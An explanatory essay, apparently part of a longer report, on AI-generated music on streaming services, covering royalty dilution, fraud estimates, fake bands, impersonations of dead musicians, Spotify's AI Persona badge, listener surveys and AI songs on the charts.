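Deezer has been licensing its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to identify AI tracks in its charts. Deezer therefore has a commercial interest in alarm about AI music, but it has also been open about how seldom people play AI tracks, which is its least alarming figure.

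### Uploads and plays

AI tracks account for 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and the company classed up to 85% of those plays in 2025 as fraudulent, generated by bots or paid schemes to collect royalties. The fraudulent share of plays across the whole catalogue was 8%. Deezer removes the plays it detects as fraudulent before it divides the royalty pool. It attributes the low share of AI plays to its policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations, so listeners might play more of them on a service without that policy.

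Spotify, which is such a service, doesn't publish comparable figures. Wu and colleagues therefore took a list of nearly all the tracks in Spotify's catalogue and looked up which ones Deezer had labelled as AI. They then followed the public play counts from January to May 2026. About 93% of the AI tracks got fewer than 1,000 plays in those five months, compared with 67.5% of the human-made ones. The researchers estimate that AI music earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties, or $13.4 million. They counted plays in every country as equally valuable and left out most tracks uploaded in 2026, so the true amount could be somewhat higher.

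They also collected 3.5 billion links showing which tracks Spotify recommends after a given track, a fairly direct test of Gioia's claim about steering. AI tracks made up 5.1% of the catalogue but only 1.2% of the recommendation network. Part of that gap exists because AI tracks are new and most of the catalogue is not. But even among tracks released since 2024, the researchers' totals imply that AI tracks made up roughly 18% of the catalogue and 6% of the network. Spotify recommended no AI tracks after 84% of human-made tracks, while nearly 40% of its recommendations after an AI track were for more AI tracks.

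This is good evidence against the idea that Spotify's algorithm pushes AI music on everybody, but it isn't conclusive, because the links don't cover Spotify's own playlists, where Dagens Nyheter found Firefly's acts. Many people can also come across AI music even if it makes up a small share of plays. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one AI track in their playlists. One such track among hundreds is enough to count, so this figure is compatible with a small share of plays.

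People keep uploading AI tracks that hardly anybody plays because the songs cost so little that an uploader can afford thousands of failures. Wu and colleagues calculate that a subscriber could make 6,000 songs a year and distribute them for about $126, or two cents each. When the researchers submitted 88 AI songs to 11 distributors, nine approved everything they received, including four that had a policy against AI music. The roughly nine million AI tracks in the data earned $13.4 million, or about $1.50 each. Most uploaders earn far less than that average, because a few hits earn most of the money. Only 7% of the AI tracks earned any royalties, and three quarters of those made less than $10.

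### What musicians lose

Suppose that a service has a royalty pool of $100 million and that AI tracks get 2% of plays, the middle of Deezer's range. If the service pays for every play, the people who uploaded those tracks receive $2 million. If it discards the 85% that are fraudulent, they receive about $0.3 million:

without filtering: $100 million × 0.02 = $2 million

with filtering: $100 million × 0.02 × 0.15 = $0.3 million

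A musician who would otherwise have earned $2,000 loses $40 in the first case and $6 in the second. At 3% of plays, the top of Deezer's range, the losses would be $60 and $9.

The filtered result, 0.3% of the pool, matches Wu and colleagues' estimate for Spotify. The match is partly luck, because Deezer's range is wide and the researchers could not remove fraudulent plays from Spotify's public counts. Still, both calculations suggest that AI tracks currently take well under 1% of royalties on a service that catches most of the fraud.

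Musicians' groups and Gioia are therefore right that mass uploads reduce musicians' income. In February 2026 several of these groups wrote in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists", according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). But the loss is small so far, and the example shows that it depends much more on how well a service catches fraud than on how many tracks people upload.

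Much of that fraud has nothing to do with AI. If 8% of all plays on Deezer are fraudulent, and AI tracks get at most 3% of plays, then AI tracks account for at most three-eighths of the fraud, and banning AI music would leave most of it in place. In the newsletter post *a modest proposal*, the musician dadadrummer recalls having written five years earlier, well before AI tracks reached the streaming market, that click farms were shrinking honest musicians' payouts.

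Deezer has nonetheless become stricter. In July 2026 it said it would take down AI tracks that people use for fraud and those nobody has streamed for at least six months. Removing the unplayed tracks will save storage but won't raise anyone's royalties.

### Forecasts and lost commissions

The most widely quoted estimate of future losses is much larger. In 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, published a study with the consultancy PMP Strategy. It forecast that AI would put nearly 25% of music creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in stronger protection, and Deezer took part in the study.

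The streaming losses that Wu and colleagues measured are far smaller. They came to $13.4 million in five months, a rate of about $32 million a year. Spotify has roughly 31% of the streaming market, so if AI music did equally well on every other service, the total would be around $100 million a year. Losses would have to grow more than fortyfold by 2028 to reach €4 billion from streaming alone. That seems unlikely, though AI uploads have grown ninefold in less than a year and a half, and more AI tracks are getting enough plays to make a reasonable profit.

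But the forecast concerns creators' revenues in general, and AI may do most of its damage to income other than streaming royalties. Mubert's most popular genres were lo-fi, ambient and chill, and its customers used the music to accompany videos, live streams and podcasts. Some of them would otherwise have hired a composer or licensed an existing recording. Others would have used free music or none, so not all 100 million tracks represent lost work.

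In 2023, one reader of Gioia's newsletter, The Honest Broker, commented that venues pay a licence fee to play music and would spend that money on AI music in the style of Coldplay if it were much cheaper. Another expected businesses to stop dealing with royalty societies and use AI for background, film and television music. Commissions lost this way don't appear in Deezer's or Spotify's figures, because the replacement track may never reach a streaming service. The most exposed composers are probably those who write the kind of background music Gioia complained about in 2022, including the 20 songwriters behind Firefly's 500 artist names.

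## Fake bands, false credits and what listeners want

In September 2023 Gioia wrote, in a passage quoted by The Music Salon, that AI tracks were "showing up everywhere, but not because they're good". He added that this music has no devoted fans, and that somebody can make money from it only while listeners aren't paying attention. He was claiming that people hear AI music without choosing it, and that they wouldn't choose it if they listened properly. The deceptions of 2025 and 2026 give considerable support to the first claim, but the second is weaker now that some AI songs have become hits.

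### The Velvet Sundown

In June 2025 an unknown rock band called the Velvet Sundown put two albums on Spotify. *The Velvet Sundown*, an explainer from Berklee, the Boston music college, lists four members, including the singer Gabe Farrow and the percussionist Orion "Rio" Del Mar. Reddit users became suspicious when the songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's automated personal playlist, and they could find almost nothing about the band. In early July the band said on its official accounts that it was a "synthetic music project" made with the help of AI. It released a third album anyway, and reached more than 1.4 million monthly listeners.

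Gioia called the band "a fraud or hoax" at the outset, according to The Blaze's *Fakelash*. "Hoax" is fair, since the members were invented. But someone else, using the name Andrew Frelon, added to the hoax by opening a false account on X, posing as the band's spokesman and fooling Rolling Stone. The indignant denials that the music was AI-generated probably came from Frelon too. The often repeated claim that the band used Suno may also have come from Frelon, so it is less certain than it sounds.

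Whether "fraud" is the right word for the Velvet Sundown depends on how the band's songs got their plays. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, the music writer Dalla Riva thought it possible that the band had bought plays from bots, but doubted it. He found its songs scattered through popular playlists such as "Vietnam War Music", among tracks by Creedence Clearwater Revival and the Rolling Stones. Someone who shuffled that playlist would take a Velvet Sundown song for an old one they didn't know. After enough plays, Spotify's software starts recommending the song to other people. The playlists seemed to come from a few accounts, and Dalla Riva suspected that the people behind the band ran those accounts, though he couldn't show it.

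This is close to what Gioia had described, except that he blamed the platforms for keeping listeners passive. Here outsiders seem to have exploited passive listening, and Spotify's software then amplified the effect. A Spotify spokesperson said the company doesn't "prioritize or benefit financially from music created using AI tools". The royalty formula supports the financial claim. Discover Weekly did include the band's songs, however, so the claim about priority is true only in the sense that nobody at Spotify need have chosen them. The proceeds were modest in any case, as The Blaze puts the payment for about a million streams at $3,000 to $5,000.

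### A new single by Blaze Foley

In July 2025 a song called "Together" appeared on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer and songwriter who died in 1989. 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* broke the story. The cover was an AI-generated picture of a man who looked nothing like Foley. Craig McDonald, whose label distributes Foley's music and manages the page, said any fan would know at once that the song wasn't his. Hot Press reported that a track called "Happened to You" had appeared under the name of another dead country singer, Guy Clark. Both songs carried the copyright mark "Syntax Error", according to Futurism, so they probably came from the same uploader.

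To get a song onto a musician's page, even a dead musician's, an uploader only has to give the distributor that musician's name as the performer. The streaming services then match the song to the existing artist page, where it appears among the real recordings unless somebody checks with the musician or the estate. In Foley's case the distributor was SoundOn, which TikTok owns.

Uploaders impersonate real musicians to reach their followers. Most AI tracks get very few plays, but Spotify recommends a musician's new releases to people who already play that musician. Even a poor imitation can earn plays if listeners don't skip it before the play counts.

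After Gioia criticised Spotify over the Foley case, a spokesperson sent him a statement, which he printed in The Honest Broker's *We Are Winning! (Update)*. Spotify said that SoundOn's track had been removed, that its rules forbid impersonating another creator, and that it can permanently remove distributors that repeatedly allow such fraud. Gioia wrote, "They acted quickly, and I give them credit for that." Spotify had never responded to one of his articles before, and he took the reply as a sign that complaints were getting through.

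McDonald suggested that whoever manages an artist's page should approve each track before it appears, according to Slashdot's summary of the 404 Media report. By October 2025, NPR had also found AI-generated songs on the pages of Uncle Tupelo, the electronic musician Sophie, who died in 2021, and the band Here We Go Magic, whose supposed new song sounded nothing like them.

### Gioia's post on the jazz musicians

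On 28 February 2026, a reader named Biff LaTourette told Gioia that Spotify had recommended an EP credited to the pianist Benny Green and the singer Freddy Cole. Gioia, a Facebook friend of Green's, asked Green about it. Green said the EP was a fake and that his manager was trying to get it taken down. It was still streaming when Gioia checked a week after Green appealed to his fans for help.

Then Justin Chesarek, a drummer in Atlanta, wrote to him about a 2026 release by the trumpeter Nat Adderley, who died in 2000. It had no trumpet on it. One picture showed a white trumpeter, which Adderley was not, and another a bassist with three hands. Twelve minutes later LaTourette sent nine more names from his Release Radar, a playlist of new music that Spotify compiles for each user:

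- the singers Jazzmeia Horn, Abbey Lincoln, Holly Cole, Gretchen Parlato, Bob Dorough and Nnenna Freelon
- the bassist Marc Johnson
- the composer and pianist Billy Strayhorn
- the saxophonist Bud Shank

By LaTourette's count, 9 of the 65 tracks on the playlist were fakes, or nearly 14%.

The evidence in The Honest Broker is stronger for some names than for others. Green's denial settles his case, and the lack of a trumpet on a trumpeter's record nearly settles Adderley's. For the other nine, the evidence is mainly LaTourette's judgment by ear. Gioia linked to the albums and invited readers to judge, but he doesn't report asking living musicians such as Horn or Parlato, or running the tracks through detection software. Strayhorn died in 1967, so a new single is suspicious but possible, since labels often release old tapes of dead jazz musicians. LaTourette is still likely to be right about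 most of the nine, given how many turned up at once. The 14% figure describes one week's playlist for one devoted jazz listener, so it can't show how common such tracks are on Spotify.

Scammers didn't start with jazz, although Gioia thinks they probably did. The false Foley and Clark songs were country, and Sophie made electronic pop. His reasoning is plausible, since jazz musicians have complicated discographies and few listeners know enough to spot a fake. A jazz player may appear on hundreds of albums under other people's names, so one more unfamiliar title doesn't look suspicious. But a jazz critic with many jazz fans among his readers will also hear about jazz fakes first. Gioia did allow that the practice might already have reached other genres.

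He asked streaming platforms to provide a simple way to report false tracks, remove the tracks immediately, and ban the companies involved. He wrote that platforms that refused should face consequences. He was angriest that Spotify had recommended the fakes, when so many deserving musicians never get that kind of promotion.

### What Spotify changed

In April 2026 Spotify launched Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists approve or reject releases before they appear under their names. McDonald had asked for roughly this nine months earlier. Bushey (2026) notes in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music* that Apple Music and YouTube Music have similar tools.

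An approval system works only if somebody uses it, and many dead musicians have no one watching their pages. *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two new singles found in August 2026 on the page of the saxophonist Sonny Criss, who died in 1977. Similar releases had appeared on the pages of the singer Jean Carne, the cornetist Red Nichols and the clarinettist Jimmie Noone, on YouTube and Amazon Music as well as Spotify. All of them named the same publisher, "Ami bacuk", and the covers of Criss's singles were drawings of anime girls.

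The Criss singles sounded more convincing than the Adderley one. They were jazz tunes with an alto saxophone and a rhythm section, and Wilkins thought that without the covers they would be difficult to tell from Criss's own work. Music identification software found no match, which rules out a known recording re-uploaded under another name but doesn't prove that a generator made the tunes. The false credit harms Criss's listeners in either case.

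Approval also doesn't stop copycats who use their own pages. One of Gioia's readers mentioned an act called "King Lizard Wizard", which had uploaded AI recreations of songs by King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, including the lyrics.

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced a separate measure for invented performers, the AI Persona badge. It marks profiles whose public identity appears to be a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify's reviewers also apply the badge to profiles above a certain audience size, a decision artists can appeal. By default, Spotify leaves badged acts out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, though listeners who follow such acts can still get them.

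The badge depends on the face and not on the music. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*, a help page, states that a badged artist's songs may be entirely human-made. This gives some odd results:

| Act | Badge? | Recommended by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented band with realistic AI portraits and AI-generated songs | Yes | No |
| Invented band with cartoon artwork and AI-generated songs | No | Possibly |
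| Real musician who releases an AI-generated song | No | Possibly |
| Person behind an AI portrait who plays every note | Yes | No |

The Velvet Sundown belongs in the first row. Anyone who wants to repeat the trick can move to the second row by changing the pictures. The entry there is "possibly" because Spotify has other controls. In September 2025 it announced a filter to tag people who upload spam and stop recommending their tracks, and it says it also tries to keep "low-effort content" out of recommendations. Still, judging identity has a practical advantage over judging sound, because whether a person exists is usually a yes-or-no question, while the use of AI in a recording is a matter of degree.

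By October Spotify had put AI persona badges on thousands of profiles and pulled more than 50 million tracks from recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). Spotify had already reported the 75 million removals in April, so that figure isn't evidence of a new crackdown. Gioia has got part of what he asked for. Spotify removes impersonations when it learns of them, and it has promised listeners a way to report AI personas. But that tool might not help someone report music falsely credited to a real musician, such as Nat Adderley.

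### Can people tell, and do they mind?

Deezer had the polling firm Ipsos survey 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025. Rankin writes in *GHOST WRITING* that respondents heard three clips, two of them AI-generated. Ninety-seven percent could not tell the AI songs from the human one, a result that made headlines. Eighty percent wanted services to label fully AI-generated music.

The 97% is stranger than it looks. If passing meant judging all three clips correctly, a person who flipped a coin for each would pass one time in eight:

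½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Only 3% passed, which is well below chance. Either people tended to take the AI clips for human performances, or Ipsos counted undecided answers as failures. The survey also used only three clips, and a different three could have given a different result. It is good evidence that AI music can fool most people, but not that nobody can hear a difference.

Even so, it weakens one part of Gioia's claim. The participants were listening on purpose and knew that some of the music might be artificial. If they still failed to identify it, paying attention protects listeners less than he supposed in 2023, when generators were much worse. Ben Camp, who teaches songwriting at Berklee, expects to lose the ability to recognize AI music within a few years. In 2025, Camp's best clue was a slightly "watery" sound, which was fading month by month.

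The demand for labels supports Gioia's case. People may care where a song came from even if they can't hear the difference. Michigan Public reported Luminate's finding that net interest in AI music fell from -13% to -20% between May and November 2025, with a notable decline among the youngest listeners. A negative figure means that more people were put off than attracted. But Luminate asked about AI music in general, and someone who dislikes the idea may still like a particular song.

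### AI songs on the charts

The first chart successes showed little about what listeners want. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads. Few people buy downloads any more, and Luminate's data suggest that about 2,500 sales were enough, which a few determined buyers could account for. Country radio stations declined to play the song.

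Later successes are harder to explain away. Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated soul singer, has more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify, and his most popular track has seven million plays, according to The Spectator. The Spectator writer's mother-in-law was among those who thought he was a real man, so his popularity fits Gioia's account at least in part. The same may be true of Sienna Rose, a suspected AI singer with three songs on Spotify's Viral 50 chart, according to *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge* (Fu, 2026).

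"Rubberz" is a better test. The Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released this imitation of 1980s synth-pop on 5 June 2026 and denied using AI. On 30 July a producer called Medasin published a technical analysis. The evidence included an unfinished version that Flexin had posted with the file name "Sonauto.mp3". Sonauto is the former name of Treblo, a free generator run by a team of four in San Francisco. One of its founders confirmed in August that somebody had used it to make the song. "Rubberz" reached number 58 on the Hot 100, the main American singles chart, and had over 35 million Spotify plays by August, according to *杀入Billboard* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

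Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) recounts that some listeners suspected AI even before the release because of snippets Flexin had posted, so this is a less clear case of concealment than his denial suggests. The argument went on for months while the song became a hit. Stereogum called it "genuinely terrible", but plenty of people evidently disagreed. Flexin is a rapper with an existing following, however, so the song's success doesn't show that an AI act could do as well by itself.

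The strongest counterexample is "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a song credited to MEOMURU that reached number one on the Top 100 of Melon, a South Korean streaming service, on 13 November 2026 and stayed there for about a week or more. Two producers used Suno for the vocals, while people planned, wrote and edited the song, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). It came out in June and spread as background music for short videos, the kind of half-listening that Gioia distrusts. But background use alone seldom keeps a song at number one, so many people must have looked it up and played it, perhaps because of its lyrics about growing up and finding that adulthood is not what one expected.

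So listeners do sometimes seek out music with an artificial voice, but it is less clear whether they become devoted. Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* refers to "living, breathing fans", but devotion would show in concert ticket sales or in listeners who return for the next album, not in play counts. Camp's best example is Hatsune Miku, a synthetic Japanese singer who fills stadiums as a hologram. Her crowds know that she isn't real. People write her songs, though, so her popularity only shows that fans can do without a human singer.

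### The case for the generators

Many of Suno's users aren't trying to deceive anyone. In Hypebot's *I Waited 30 Years to Hear My Songs* (2026), a guest author describes using AI to turn thirty years of lyrics in a notebook into finished songs. Camp argues more generally that these tools open music-making to people who grew up far from any music scene or have a disability that prevents them from performing. Some musicians hum a riff, have a generator build an arrangement around it, then add instruments and mix the result. Camp asks whether that is AI music or human music, and there is no good answer. Gioia's phrase "AI tracks" describes a bot farm's output far better than it describes the work of these musicians.

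Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, has made this case badly. He said on the podcast 20VC in January 2025 that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music, because it takes so much time and practice. The remark offended musicians, and he later said he regretted it. It was also a poor sales pitch. The Hypebot author kept writing lyrics for thirty years with no prospect of hearing them, presumably because they enjoyed it. For someone like that, the appeal of a generator is that it does the part they couldn't do, not that it spares them work they dislike.

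Defenders also point out that musicians have feared machines before. In 1906 the bandleader John Philip Sousa warned that player pianos and phonographs would stop amateurs from learning to play. Dalla Riva adds radio, electric microphones, drum machines and pitch correction to the list. A reader commenting on one of Gioia's 2023 posts recalled hiring the celebrated session drummer Vinnie Colaiuta to improve a track made with sampled drums. The session was great fun, but the reader admitted that Colaiuta hadn't noticeably improved the track.

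These precedents are less comforting than they seem. In the drum machine story, the producer turned out not to need the drummer. With the player piano, composers got a share because Congress made piano roll manufacturers pay them in 1909. Gioia's reader drew a similar lesson and wanted AI companies to pay for the music they use. Dalla Riva recalls Milli Vanilli, the duo who lost their Grammy because other people had sung their songs. That deception required singers, two front men and a record contract. An AI version costs a few dollars and can be repeated thousands of times, so he wants distributors to cap how many songs an account can release.

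Spotify's remedy is more open to objection than Gioia's complaint. If most people can't hear the difference between AI and human music, leaving AI personas out of recommendations won't make the recommendations sound any better to them. A label would be enough for listeners who care who made the music. Exclusion mainly benefits musicians who would otherwise have to compete with the AI personas. Spotify nearly admits this when it says that its programming favours "authentic artists building careers in music". That is a respectable aim, but it does more for musicians than for listeners' taste. It also hurts singers who use an AI portrait to protect their privacy.

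Gioia has answered some of these objections. He has welcomed the idea of many people making their own music, so he doesn't object to the lyricist and the notebook unless the songs are sold as something else. Another of his readers argued that most people treat music as background and don't care who made it. Gioia had already conceded that such listeners exist, and he complained that platforms profit from producing more of them. He doesn't address the comparison with earlier machines in his posts on the Foley and jazz impersonations. He also wrote both posts before "Rubberz" and the Korean number one, which are the best evidence so far against his prediction that listeners won't seek out AI songs.
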